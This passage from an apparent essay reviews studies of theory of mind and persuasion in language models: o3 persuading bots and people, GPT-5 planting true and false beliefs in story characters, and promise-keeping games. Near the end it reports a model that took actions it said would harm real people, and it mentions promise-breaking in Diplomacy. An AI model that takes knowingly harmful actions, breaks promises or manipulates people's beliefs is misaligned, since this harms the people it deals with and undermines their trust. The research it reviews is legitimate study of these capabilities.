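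$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that, in that case, both helpful facts are revealed. The result peaks at about 7.5 percent, when *n* = 6.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the highest-scoring proposal. The persuader could see what the bot knew and valued in half of the games, and had to ask in the rest. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played 200 games, and 124 people played about 400.

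When the bot's knowledge and values were visible, o3 persuaded it in 65 percent of games, while people did so in 22 percent. When they were hidden, people succeeded in 29 percent of games and o3 in 6 percent, no better than chance. In those games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Two facts are enough to win, so o3 probably lost many games by revealing too much.

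Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, and suggest that it relies on associations where people use a causal model. They also list other possible explanations, which are that o3 has trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it has learned, that it is poorly suited to such an unhelpful partner, and that GPT-4o made mistakes when it sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures for the bot.

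The results with visible mental states make the associative explanation less convincing. To win those games, o3 had to work out which new beliefs would change the bot's choice, given what the bot wanted. Moore and colleagues think it could do this with the rule of thumb that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. But that rule is very close to the law that theory-theorists consider central to our understanding of minds, that people do what they believe will get them what they want. The experiment is stronger evidence that o3 failed to find out what it needed to know, or to wait until it had, than that it lacked any causal model.

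The warehouse planner would face much the same practical problem. Nobody gives it a list of what the supplier believes and values. If it doesn't ask her the right questions before it sends the price demand, being good at calculating her response will not help.

### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. The researchers assigned them values to act on and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

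| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind visible | People, target's mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with their own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate in every comparison. Its lead was statistically significant when it could see what the target knew and valued (p = 0.005 with assigned values and p = 0.013 with real ones), but not when this information was hidden.

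These experiments were also small. The researchers kept only 184 of 413 games in the second and 146 of 422 in the third, mostly because they dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. In the third experiment, o3's 94 percent comes from only 18 games, and its improvement from 43 percent was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed these exclusions. Its lead over people in the visible games remained significant.

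The game was not designed to reward the way o3 won. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 asked on average fewer than one question for every two games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot, after reading the same conversations, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2 percent of those games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

In the second experiment, people's choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19 percent of games they were better, so the results do not show that o3 fooled its targets. When two proposals scored the same, the bot stuck with its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader because they had nothing to lose. People also volunteered information, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment, so o3 did not have to find out what they wanted.

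Cooperation can't explain everything, because the facts people volunteered should have helped persuaders find arguments that would also work on the bot. In the third experiment, some targets may have changed what they valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Moore and colleagues suggest that the sheer amount of information may also have been persuasive, or that o3 may have drawn on familiar arguments about each topic.

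People used little planning theory of mind here too. They asked 6.1 questions per game with the bot, but only 1.6 with assigned values and 1.3 with real ones. This fits Kristin Andrews's view that we think about mental states mainly in unusual cases. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that such reasoning is tiring, so people save it for when nothing easier works on their partner.

A planner might therefore talk a supplier into a lower price without understanding her at all, but that doesn't mean it can predict whether she will still deliver in December. The experiments measured one choice at the end of one conversation, whereas a supplier may agree on the phone and resent it for months. Participants also learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to o3. In the Diplomacy games where people knew they faced an AI, Cicero persuaded them about half as often as other people did.

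### Changing beliefs without talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ruled out rhetoric by giving models no chance to argue. The models had to give imaginary characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Ben believe that a parcel is in the office when it is in the storeroom, a model could let him see it in the office, send him out and then move it to the storeroom. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or several goals at once.

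GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so they were probably better at this than the average person. The story's setting, such as a hospital, a hotel or a military base, affected their results less than any model's. The models' sensitivity to setting resembles GPT-4o's trouble with fruit and films, although the problem was much milder in GPT-5.

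Everyone tested was less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about one-sixth as high for false beliefs. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but the simplest explanation is that creating a false belief takes more work, because the model has to control what a character doesn't see.

The study also compared how well models acted in a situation with how well they answered questions about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at answering questions, while GPT-5 was about equally good at both. Together with the results from the strategic games, this suggests that the gap between predicting and adapting was a weakness of particular models and not a permanent feature of language models.

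GPT-5's result on these tasks doesn't show that it would have won the hidden games that o3 lost. The characters move only when the model moves them, so it can work out exactly what each of them has seen. They also have no wishes, grievances or reasons to mislead anyone. Like the games in which o3 could see the bot's mental states, these tasks require planning with known mental states, whereas the warehouse system would first have to discover them. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may also be better at discovering mental states.

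### Promises, loyalty and harm

Of the games described so far, only the prisoner's dilemma involves cooperation that a partner can withdraw, and its tit-for-tat player follows its rule regardless of what anyone has promised. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proposes four games for testing language models, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with promises, in which a player has to judge over time whether the partner's commitments are credible. The paper also defines functional theory of mind more strictly than Riemer and colleagues do. A model's behaviour has to be consistent with representing what others know and want, updating that representation from what it observes, and using it to decide, so a good rule for responding to others' moves is not enough.

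Such a game tests whether a model can tell when to trust a partner, but it doesn't directly test whether the model understands why people keep promises that cost them money. To test that, researchers could describe Vanberg's partner switch to a language model and ask how often people would roll the die for someone they had promised to roll for, and how often for someone who had received the same promise from another person. If a model treats promises as working only by raising expectations, it would predict the same rate in both cases, but the students in Vanberg's experiment rolled more often in the first.

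The researchers would need a new experiment, however, because Vanberg published his results in 2008 and they may be in a model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann describe the same problem with the classic false-belief tests. To cover loyalty, the researchers would also need people with a history together and have to wait to see who left.

Earlier tests of promise-breaking in Diplomacy measured how language models behaved, which is separate from how well they predict people. A model could forecast precisely how much a broken promise would hurt someone and still break it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that a language model often took actions that it said would harm real people when asked about them directly.

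An answer to a direct question may not reveal what guided the action, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model considered the harm and discounted it. Still, the case differs from rock-paper-scissors, where Llama 2 failed to use a prediction that would have improved its own score. A more capable model with the same goal would have used it. A prediction that somebody will suffer improves a planner's score only if the suffering affects something in its goal. If the warehouse planner learned that its price demand would ruin the packaging firm, it would have a reason to hold back as long as it still needed the boxes.
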